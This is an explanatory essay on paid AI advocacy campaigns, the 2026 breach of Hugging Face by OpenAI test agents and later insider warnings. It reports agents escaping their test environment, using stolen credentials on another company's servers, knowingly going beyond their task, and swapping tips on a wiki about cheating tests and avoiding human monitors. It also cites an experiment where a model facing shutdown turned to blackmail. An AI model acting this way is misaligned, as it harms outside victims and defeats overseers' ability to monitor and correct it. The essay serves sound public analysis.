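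In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video promoting Build American AI's message. Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the agency running it, sent an invitation to take part. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reprints long passages of the report. In a sample script, the speaker has just learned that China is "trying really hard to beat the US in AI", worries that it could get her children's data and take American jobs, and says she is on "Team USA".

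The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. According to a briefing document, the campaign would next look for left-leaning political commentators, business and technology leaders, and men who post about lifestyle. These are unusual advocates for a position that President Trump shares, but the campaign presumably wanted them because their followers would be unlikely to accept the same message from a Republican.

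In one of the posts, Megan Linke, who covers family and children's sports on Instagram, explained how AI keeps her organised and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". In another, Uche Madson told 412,000 followers that investing in American AI was important for innovation and jobs. Both women labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither said who was paying. The Tech Oversight Project calls such posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which is slightly unfair because these two were labelled. But a viewer who saw the label on a video about getting organised would probably guess that an app had paid for it, not a political group.

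Transformer found that Build American AI had also spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, and that these had 10 to 12 million views by March. About 500,000 people signed up, at a cost of about a dollar each, and the group described them as "grassroots" advocates. Some of the advertisements called on Congress to act, but the group's template letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

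A third operation is harder to attribute. The Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, published Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* in November 2026. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, followed shortened links in posts on X and found that they passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. More than 80 influencers had posted such links to articles about AI, and most gave no sign that anyone had paid them. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor.

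The other posts may have had different sponsors. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which it would be strange for Brockman to fund, and three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. The Midas Project has its own ties to creators, since a Frame fellow was assigned to make videos about AI companies with it. That doesn't make the link-tracing wrong, and Dowdell published the data for others to check.

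### The two campaigns compared

| | Safety groups | Build American AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funder | Named organisations, supported by donors and foundations | Mostly unknown; $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025 |
| Disclosure | The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support | Two known posts carried an advertising label without the sponsor's name |
| Control of the script | Frame and the Future of Life Institute set topics; ControlAI's terms are unknown | Sample lines and a briefing document |
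| Message | People could lose control of AI; it also threatens jobs | America must beat China and keep AI jobs at home |
| Known reach | 3.4 million views for two ControlAI videos; an estimated 7 million for Frame's first cohort | 10 to 12 million views for the sign-up advertisements; no totals for the influencers' posts |

The safety groups' sponsorships are better disclosed, partly because the groups sponsor YouTube videos. YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels* tells creators to declare any paid promotion, and YouTube then puts a label at the start of the video. Disclosure let critics of the SciShow episode attack ControlAI by name. The Future of Life Institute's rule is loose, though, because it requires creators to disclose its support only "in a manner appropriate for their platform". Nobody seems to have checked how many comply.

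Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, described an offer from a lobbying firm in a video on 5 September 2026. According to Huxiu, the firm wouldn't name its client and offered her a high fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. The script was already written and specified which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. The story rests on Hossenfelder's word, and without the client's name, the offer can't be linked to ControlAI or any other known group. If her account is accurate, someone on the safety side wanted more control over a presenter than SM4's sample lines suggest.

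The figures for reach don't show which side is winning. A view of a short advertisement isn't comparable to a view of a SciShow episode, and the influencers' posts could have had millions of views or very few. Mox, one of the organisations behind Frame, estimated that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, the $5,000 offered for one TikTok would buy 10,000 hours.

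### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Viewers, as well as sponsors, reward creators for frightening titles. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot that was about to be switched off raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent it. The video flopped. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him change "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video got 10 million views. He told this story on stage at Frame's closing event, to creators who had come to learn how to talk about AI.

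Spartz didn't invent the detail, but the new title made it harder for viewers to tell what kind of evidence it was. Huxiu points out that the model turned to blackmail in up to 96% of trials after researchers had deliberately closed off every legitimate option, and that the rate was zero in ordinary conditions. Such an experiment can show what a model is capable of under those constraints, but not how often a chatbot would resort to blackmail in someone's office.

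The change of title wasn't a controlled test either. YouTube sometimes starts recommending a video long after its release, so this one might have recovered under its old title. Creators will still conclude that the new title worked, and they have a reason to copy it even without a sponsor, because videos with more views usually earn more. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how a superhuman AI might take over, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Build American AI's sample script also relies on fear, but of China rather than a chatbot.

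### "Doomers", Anthropic and the attack on Altman's home

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI and crypto adviser at the White House and has launched an AI super PAC, blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. The phrase, modeled on "military-industrial complex", suggests a network that benefits from the alarm it spreads. Such a network exists in the sense that the same few funders, fellowships and creators keep appearing together, but it is much less clear that they turned the public against AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. If the people in this network had shaped public opinion, their main fear would probably rank higher.

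Super PACs backed by the industry more specifically accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn are among the movement's largest donors and were early investors in Anthropic. The company was also the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter federal rules and presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech". Transformer cited this as an example of spin on the pro-regulation side.

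Anthropic replies that all AI companies need more scrutiny, itself included. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind AI 2027, says that people in the movement aren't raising the alarm in order to help AI companies, but he worries that many are "too cozy" with the companies and avoid proposals that would hurt them. The accusation fits Public First Action better than ControlAI, which wants national laws against developing superintelligence and a treaty with inspections and sanctions, like those for nuclear weapons.

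The Trump administration has also run a campaign of pro-AI memes that casts effective altruists as the enemy, as Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on AI safety or fund it.

The most serious accusation came after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, and others in the industry blamed the "doomers" for their incendiary rhetoric. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the account is genuine, the alleged attacker was at least interested in the argument that AI could kill everyone. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and no public evidence connects the attack to a paid video.

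Lehane also has to explain which rhetoric he means, because Altman signed the 2023 statement that named extinction as a risk, and the same warning can't be incitement only when other people give it. A narrower complaint is more reasonable. Someone who tells ten million strangers that a handful of named executives are about to kill their children should expect that a few listeners may be unstable, and should say plainly that violence is wrong and would not help. The possibility of violence would be a reason to word warnings carefully, but not to keep quiet about a danger that might be real.

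Critics on the other side accuse the safety groups of presenting industry propaganda as science education. Brown said this about SciShow, and fromjason.xyz described the organisations behind such warnings as "lobbying firms cosplaying academic nonprofits". ControlAI lobbies openly. It had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, and it publishes such figures to attract donors. The charge of concealment is stronger against Build American AI, whose representatives didn't address Transformer's questions about the sign-up campaign. When the group launched, the heads of Leading the Future said it would challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

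Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, objects to the money on both sides. She says it has led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### Payment and sincerity

Hank Green took money from ControlAI for an episode called "We've Lost Control of AI". Asked later for his own view, he said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other views seriously and found the technology "very weird". He doesn't seem to have lied to his viewers, though a cynic could easily read this answer as a confession. People can lose control of a machine without dying of it, and science presenters often explain positions they don't fully share. Green also pointed to unpaid interviews on his personal channel with critics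 of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Viewers who took the episode as a sign that he expected to die from AI were mistaken.

The main question is whether the creator would have said the same thing unpaid. Sponsors often look for people who already agree with them, and then the money pays for more videos without changing the creators' opinions. The founder of Frame turned down a six-figure consulting job to work on AI safety before the fellowship existed. The mothers on Instagram may also believe what they said, since plenty of Americans want their country to lead in AI. But their wording closely follows the campaign's themes, and neither answered WIRED's questions.

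Payment should still be treated as some evidence that a speaker is insincere. Suppose that nine in ten influencers who don't care about China would accept $5,000 to warn about it, but only three in ten of those who do care would, because the rest dislike selling political opinions. A viewer who first put the odds that a speaker was sincere at four to one should lower them to four to three after learning of the fee. The drop should be larger if the speaker has to follow a fixed script, which leaves less freedom, or is paid for each click, which gives more reason to exaggerate. A long record of saying the same thing unpaid should cancel most of the drop.

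### Whether suspicion spreads

Viewers who learn that one creator took money might distrust only that creator, or they might decide that everyone who talks about AI has been paid to say what they say. Hossenfelder says that most such deals are never disclosed. Viewers who believe her can't tell a presenter with no sponsor from one who is hiding a sponsor. Huxiu comes close to the second conclusion, treating both fear of AI and enthusiasm for it as things created with money. The forum user who watched Brown's video and then looked for another YouTuber's backers was similarly suspicious. But these are individual reactions, and people who aren't bothered by a sponsorship seldom write about it.

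Nobody appears to have tested this with videos about AI. Researchers could show people the same clip with no label, with the word "advertisement", or with the sponsor's name, and ask how much they trust the speaker and a different, unpaid creator. If naming the sponsor lowered trust in both, disclosure would do some harm to unpaid creators. Neither side has published a survey of its viewers' opinions before and after a campaign, though Build American AI has $50 million in reserve and could easily afford one.

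## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the claim that it was a marketing stunt

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days, people online were calling the breach a marketing stunt. Enough evidence has since come out to judge whether they were right.

### The order of disclosure

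The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that an "autonomous AI agent system" had accessed some of its internal datasets and credentials, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It didn't name OpenAI, because it didn't yet know whose model was responsible. The story was in the news by 20 July. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), very few earlier cyberattacks led by an AI agent were on record.

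OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alarm on 19 July set off an investigation, and a day later staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents had done it. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July in a statement headed "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Two long reports followed on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

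### What commenters accused OpenAI of

Some people thought OpenAI had staged the attack. In *So an AI agent went rogue. Really?* (2026), a thread on a forum for users of the Linux system EndeavourOS, one person called it a publicity stunt for a new model, and another said it was meant to raise OpenAI's share price when the company went public. A third wondered whether OpenAI's engineers had arranged the attack with Hugging Face beforehand, admitting that this sounded "very conspiratorial" but thinking both companies capable of it.

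Others accepted that the attack was real and objected to how OpenAI used it. Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, wrote that the "PR spin is a little too clean" and that both companies came out looking great, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Timnit Gebru thought OpenAI was playing the incident down and had expected someone to go to prison, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. In a LinkedIn post that more than 1,300 people liked, she called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", meaning that it made an offence look like a partnership. The forum users had instead complained that OpenAI was making its models look more powerful than they were.

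Other critics objected to the word "rogue". Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, told Straight Arrow that it let the company blame the model for a botched experiment. One forum user argued that if a man loaded a truck with explosives, fitted it with a device that floors the accelerator and jerks the wheel at random, and sent it down a motorway, nobody would say the truck had gone rogue. The comparison shows why the company is responsible, but the man in it means to cause a crash, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

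Some commenters said there was nothing to fear because the models have no intentions. A Bluesky user called Archer told the journalist Casey Newton that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Another, Geoff, wrote that the model wasn't sentient and had simply learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton quoted both in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

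People often combined these accusations without noticing that they conflict. One forum user called the hack a marketing stunt at best and incompetent research at worst, and thought it was probably both. Others in the same thread demanded to know why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI, which makes little sense if Hugging Face had consented to the attack.

Nobody knows how many people believed the breach was a marketing stunt. Alderson's impression from reading the commentary, reported in *The first known runaway AI agent*, was that "the majority of people think this is a marketing stunt", but no pollster appears to have asked. The visible comments under Hugging Face's own notice include jokes about the Terminator films and questions about how to defend a small company, but no claims of a stunt. Perhaps people became suspicious only once a famous company with something to sell was involved. But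 the notice's readers were mostly developers, and the site has hidden nine of the comments.

### Whether OpenAI staged the attack

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first account of the breach and didn't name OpenAI, although a company that staged an attack to advertise its models would want to be named. Hugging Face guessed that the attacker had used either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It also complained that commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from a hacker, and it praised the Chinese open model it used instead. Alderson asks why anyone would write that into a coordinated campaign for OpenAI. It would be strange for such a campaign to open by recommending a competitor's product, even if, as a believer in the stunt could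 argue, the five-day gap was meant to build suspense.

The attack also harmed Hugging Face, which had to rebuild part of its systems and advised its users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts. The company did benefit from the publicity, as its chief executive, Clément Delangue, used an interview recorded in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) to argue for open models, which are central to its business. But he also said that OpenAI's engineers had made mistakes, that cyberattacks by AI agents must stay illegal, and that he had reported the attack to the authorities because he was obliged to.

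Hugging Face's report to the police is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that the breach was staged. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), quotes an X user who argued that, if the breach was staged, either Hugging Face lied to the police or OpenAI decided it would be good for business to commit a serious crime against a company that could sue it. The FBI declined to comment on whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, so the public has only the two companies' word for their dealings with law enforcement.

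The forum user who suspected publicity for a new model had some reason to at first. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack partly to "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a preview of a product. A week later it said the model was a research prototype, never intended for the public, and had been locked away. OpenAI also says it paused part of its training programme and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Outsiders can't tell how much the pause hurt the company, and by early September it was releasing another new model, Astra. Still, boasting about this skill was risky because, as Newton pointed out, OpenAI promises in its own safety policy to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until adequate safeguards are in place.

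Outside investigators confirmed much of the story. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. The investigators concluded that roughly 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face had separately recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions on its own systems. Even with AI, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's help or extraordinary luck to fabricate agent records that fit what Hugging Face had seen.

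The investigation had serious limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. The researchers had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI tools that made mistakes. One of them jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

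David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, argued that groups like METR can't push too hard because they depend on the companies for access. METR partly concedes this. Its authors say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This is a good reason to doubt that the public has heard everything about OpenAI's conduct. But it gives little reason to think the attack never happened, because an investigator who is too friendly to OpenAI would be more likely to understate a failure than to invent one.

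### What OpenAI kept quiet

OpenAI did not publicise another incident involving runaway agents. For about two months, its agents had used DseWiki, a mostly abandoned German programming site, to swap tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in early September, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone, but this did not fully address the accusation about executives.

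The wiki episode is the best evidence against the staging theory. *Global Swarming*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, points out that a company hoping to profit from frightening stories would not hide one. OpenAI might have wanted one spectacular incident but not two, since two look like a pattern of neglect. But the wiki edits, documented by an outside research group called the Nightingale collective, also showed that OpenAI's agents had been doing this kind of thing unprompted for months. If the agents were already getting out by themselves, OpenAI had no need to stage a breach.

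OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki episode as similar to cases of misalignment (an AI system acting against its makers' intentions) that it had already published. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases and promised to propose one. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes the full statement. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar incidents. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. The European Commission, whose rules require companies to report serious incidents, confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

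Within days, independent researchers found other websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data without permission (Fortune, 2026). On 17 September OpenAI described six incidents, the first under its new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In mid-October it added four involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these as critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

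These disclosures made the idea of a single planned stunt very hard to believe, and gave people better reasons to distrust OpenAI. The company deserves little credit for candour, because it promised the framework only after journalists had exposed the wiki episode. Even its prompt confession in July is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack and had gone to the police, so OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its part secret for long. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an AI safety worker suspected that the public might never have heard about any of this if Hugging Face had kept silent. The writer had previously found the idea of an AI escaping from a test ridiculous, but now thinks that serious loss of control is likely unless society responds.

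Doubters could also come to believe that the breach was real without becoming alarmed. In late October, Higgins (2026) complained in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the press had uncritically accepted the industry's account of powerful agents, when OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. Higgins doesn't say that the breach was fake, but he denies that it was "hacking". He is wrong about that, because the agents used stolen credentials to run their own commands on another company's servers. Poor restrictions explain how they were able to do it.

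### How OpenAI used the publicity

The complaint about spin is much stronger, and the evidence for it is in OpenAI's own statement of 21 July. The headline used the word "partner", and the statement included a chart comparing how well AI models carry out long cyberattacks, invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models, and ended with a friendly quotation from Delangue. It also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the suspicious activity "internally". That was true, but the later timeline shows that the team discovered it three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

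The word "rogue" came from journalists and doesn't appear in OpenAI's statement. OpenAI did describe its models as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths", and said much less about what its staff had failed to do. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that by 24 July other people in the industry wanted more information.

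OpenAI's tone had changed by late August. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred" and admitted that one of its teams had noticed early signs in late May. If the company had written this in July, Hutchins would have had less reason to complain. But spin in a company's account of an incident doesn't mean that the danger was small.

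### Newton and "AI denialism"

Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, used the term "AI denialism" for the habit of dismissing worries about AI safety even as the models quickly improve. At the top of the column he disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and benefits when its rival looks careless. But his argument is based on facts that OpenAI later confirmed, namely that it had lost control of its models, that they had broken into another company, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

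He thinks that "follow the money" feels clever to say but often leads to conspiracy theories, and compares it with the claim that climate scientists are only after grants. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wrote, more rudely, that some people become "staggeringly credulous as long as the story sounds cynical". This describes some of the forum users well. One wrote that if an account comes from people who make a living from AI, "you can be certain it didn't actually happen" as they described. Anyone who followed that rule would reject true confessions as well as false boasts, which is cynicism in the strict sense.

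Newton is less convincing about spin. He doubts that any benefit from looking powerful could outweigh the risk of having a model that OpenAI can't control. But by 21 July the breach had already happened and OpenAI could choose only how to describe it, so a flattering description had little downside. Newton's argument works against people who think OpenAI planned the attack, but it doesn't answer Ceylan and Hutchins.

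His reply to people who said that models have no intentions is stronger. He argues that a company whose servers are under attack will not care whether the attacker is sentient, and that if models learn to misbehave from science fiction, that is a reason to worry more. Several of the people who most dislike humanlike language about AI agree that the danger is real. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio calls a group of agents a "stochastic flock" because he thinks there is no mind behind their words, but he still considers their behaviour worth worrying about. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a viral post about "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. According to Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's summary dangerously misleading, but agreed that the agents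 had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing needed to improve a great deal.

Newton's label is therefore too broad if it covers everyone who objected to the word "rogue". He says the arguments he heard are invitations to stop thinking about AI. That is a fair description of Archer's and Geoff's arguments, but many critics of the word wanted people to think harder about the company. Newton himself says the companies are responsible for what their models do and don't fully control those models.

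### Khlaaf and ordinary negligence

Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disliked the word "rogue" from the start. On 22 July she wrote that it encouraged groupthink, as Common Dreams reported. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), broadcast on 3 September, she argued in full that OpenAI had trained agents to hack, set them an impossible task in an insecure environment and failed to watch them. She said it then suited OpenAI to talk as if the models had minds of their own, because this excused the company and made its product sound unstoppable.

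Khlaaf never suggests that the attack was fake, and her argument depends on it being real. She thinks the most important charge against OpenAI is negligence. If OpenAI had arranged the attack with Hugging Face, nothing would have escaped and OpenAI would be cleared of that charge, even though staging an attack sounds like a harsher accusation.

OpenAI's own admissions support much of what she says. The company had monitoring software but wasn't running it on these tests, and it concluded that the current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the protections it normally builds into ChatGPT could make such behaviour over a hundred times rarer. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other security researchers called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

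She goes too far when she says that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Better monitoring might well have stopped them in time, but that isn't certain. The agents also weren't simply following instructions, since some noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was beyond their task and did it anyway, while a few refused. A more secure environment would not change how a model behaves once it finds a way out, so OpenAI has to fix both the environment and the models' behavior.

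Khlaaf disagrees most sharply with METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf says METR lacked the system logs it needed and drew large conclusions from the agents' messages. Cotra's figure is a personal judgment that nobody could measure. Khlaaf's reassurance is also doubtful. She says only a handful of companies and governments can afford to run agents on this scale, but OpenAI expects many other models, including free ones, to reach similar abilities soon. OpenAI has a reason to say this because it sells cyber defence, but AI has been getting cheaper quickly.

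Khlaaf wants the law to require audits of AI companies like those in aviation and nuclear power, by auditors whom the company doesn't choose and who see everything they ask for. She has done such work herself. In a quotation published by the AI Now Institute, she argues that "if we can get access to nuclear systems or airplane systems", AI companies can open up too. Her distrust differs from cynicism because she gives reasons for it and can say what would change her mind, and an AI company could meet her conditions.

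Similar demands have come from people who expect far worse from AI than Khlaaf does. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand accountability and stronger safeguards rather than marvel at the chemical. Khlaaf makes the same point with Chernobyl, where a reactor with no intelligence ran out of control. She told PBS that while at OpenAI she had argued for regulation as strict as that of nuclear plants. She didn't believe the predictions of catastrophe, but thought that colleagues who did should want regulation at least that strict.

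## Warnings from insiders in 2026 and the claim that danger sells

Outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face breach because it had already happened, but most warnings about AI are predictions. Nobody can check a prediction in advance, so listeners tend to judge the person making it. Three warnings from industry insiders drew wide attention in 2026. In February Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote that AI would soon take over much office work. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Critics saw all three warnings as sales pitches, although the men had very different things to gain and lose.

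### Shumer's essay on jobs

Shumer told people who work at a screen that AI was coming for significant parts of their jobs, and that AI capable of massive disruption could exist by the end of the year. He cited Amodei, who had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The essay got 33 million views and 53,000 likes on X, according to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*

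Of the three men, Shumer had the most direct commercial interest. Tim Rice, a bureau chief at the conservative Daily Wire, mocked him for selling AI tools while telling people that their only way out was to pay for tools like his. Nothing suggests that the essay harmed Shumer, and a reader frightened into trying AI at work might have become his customer.

Rice's colleague Matt Walsh thought the article was very good and said AI would wipe out millions of jobs. Both could be right, since Rice was talking about the seller and Walsh about the job market. Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer who reviews films for the Washington Examiner, said Shumer was lying for engagement and that AI couldn't do any of what he described. People can at least test the second claim, which has held up poorly because AI has improved so quickly since February.

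Jeffrey Bilbro, an editor, called the essay "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest. Megan McArdle of The Washington Post replied that if AI-generated word salad could convince so many people, they should expect AI to be very disruptive. Her reply is clever, but doing a lawyer's job takes much more than writing a persuasive essay.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

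Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. In seven posts on X, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives, if anything, sounded calmer in the press than in private. As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate against the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

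The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate is a personal judgment about systems that don't exist yet, and Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A third researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

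*I Agree With Jacob*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. That was about 28 times as many as Jan Leike got when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got only about a million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped Coxon, because Americans had since turned against data centres. Popular posts also get shared because they are already popular, whether or not they are true, so Coxon's reach doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

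Coxon reportedly forfeited all his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested, ten weeks before the company's listing enriched its staff. He also said he was leaving the industry. In return he got fame, including prime-time television interviews, and perhaps a future as a campaigner.

The Daily Wire called the resignation an "op", or planned influence operation, to help Anthropic get regulation that would cripple its competitors. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive about 20 minutes before Coxon posted, and officers of three AI policy groups reposted him within 15 minutes. All three groups or their affiliates had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Coxon told Fox News that he hadn't coordinated with any third party. He had obviously spoken to the newspaper beforehand, but paddo points out that people who leave with a message usually arrange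 press coverage.

The fact that the publicity was planned is weak evidence that Anthropic planned it. To do so, the company would have had to want a departing employee to say publicly that it was behaving irresponsibly, weeks before it asked investors for money. The Daily Wire adds that Coxon may still own OpenAI shares. That is possible, but he also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would be unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

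The Daily Wire makes a stronger point about his experience. Accounts of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to five months, and his job wasn't in safety, so he is a better witness to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Hubinger knows Anthropic much better but still works there, so he gave up less by speaking. Still, a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to have its head of alignment announce that it has no plan.

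Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't said what to do about the danger, but he had suggested a ban. Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, made a better complaint in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. He wrote that Coxon gave hardly any detail about how AI would wipe people out, and that journalists repeated round numbers without asking for evidence.

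### Amodei's call for slower development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had shown him what a swarm of badly behaved agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

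He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether companies were keeping their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and asked governments to require it of other companies.

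Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei also argued that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage. If he is right, Anthropic would give up much less under his proposal than Coxon did by resigning. Amodei's essay is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, though Anthropic would take some risk by opening itself to evaluators, who might find something embarrassing.

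In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says. But Karpf thinks Amodei puts his ambitions ahead of his concern, since he wasn't worried enough to delay the stock market listing. Karpf also thinks all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic had also removed a promise to halt development if it couldn't control its models' risks. That promise could have been very expensive to keep, and dropping it makes the new commitments look less reliable.

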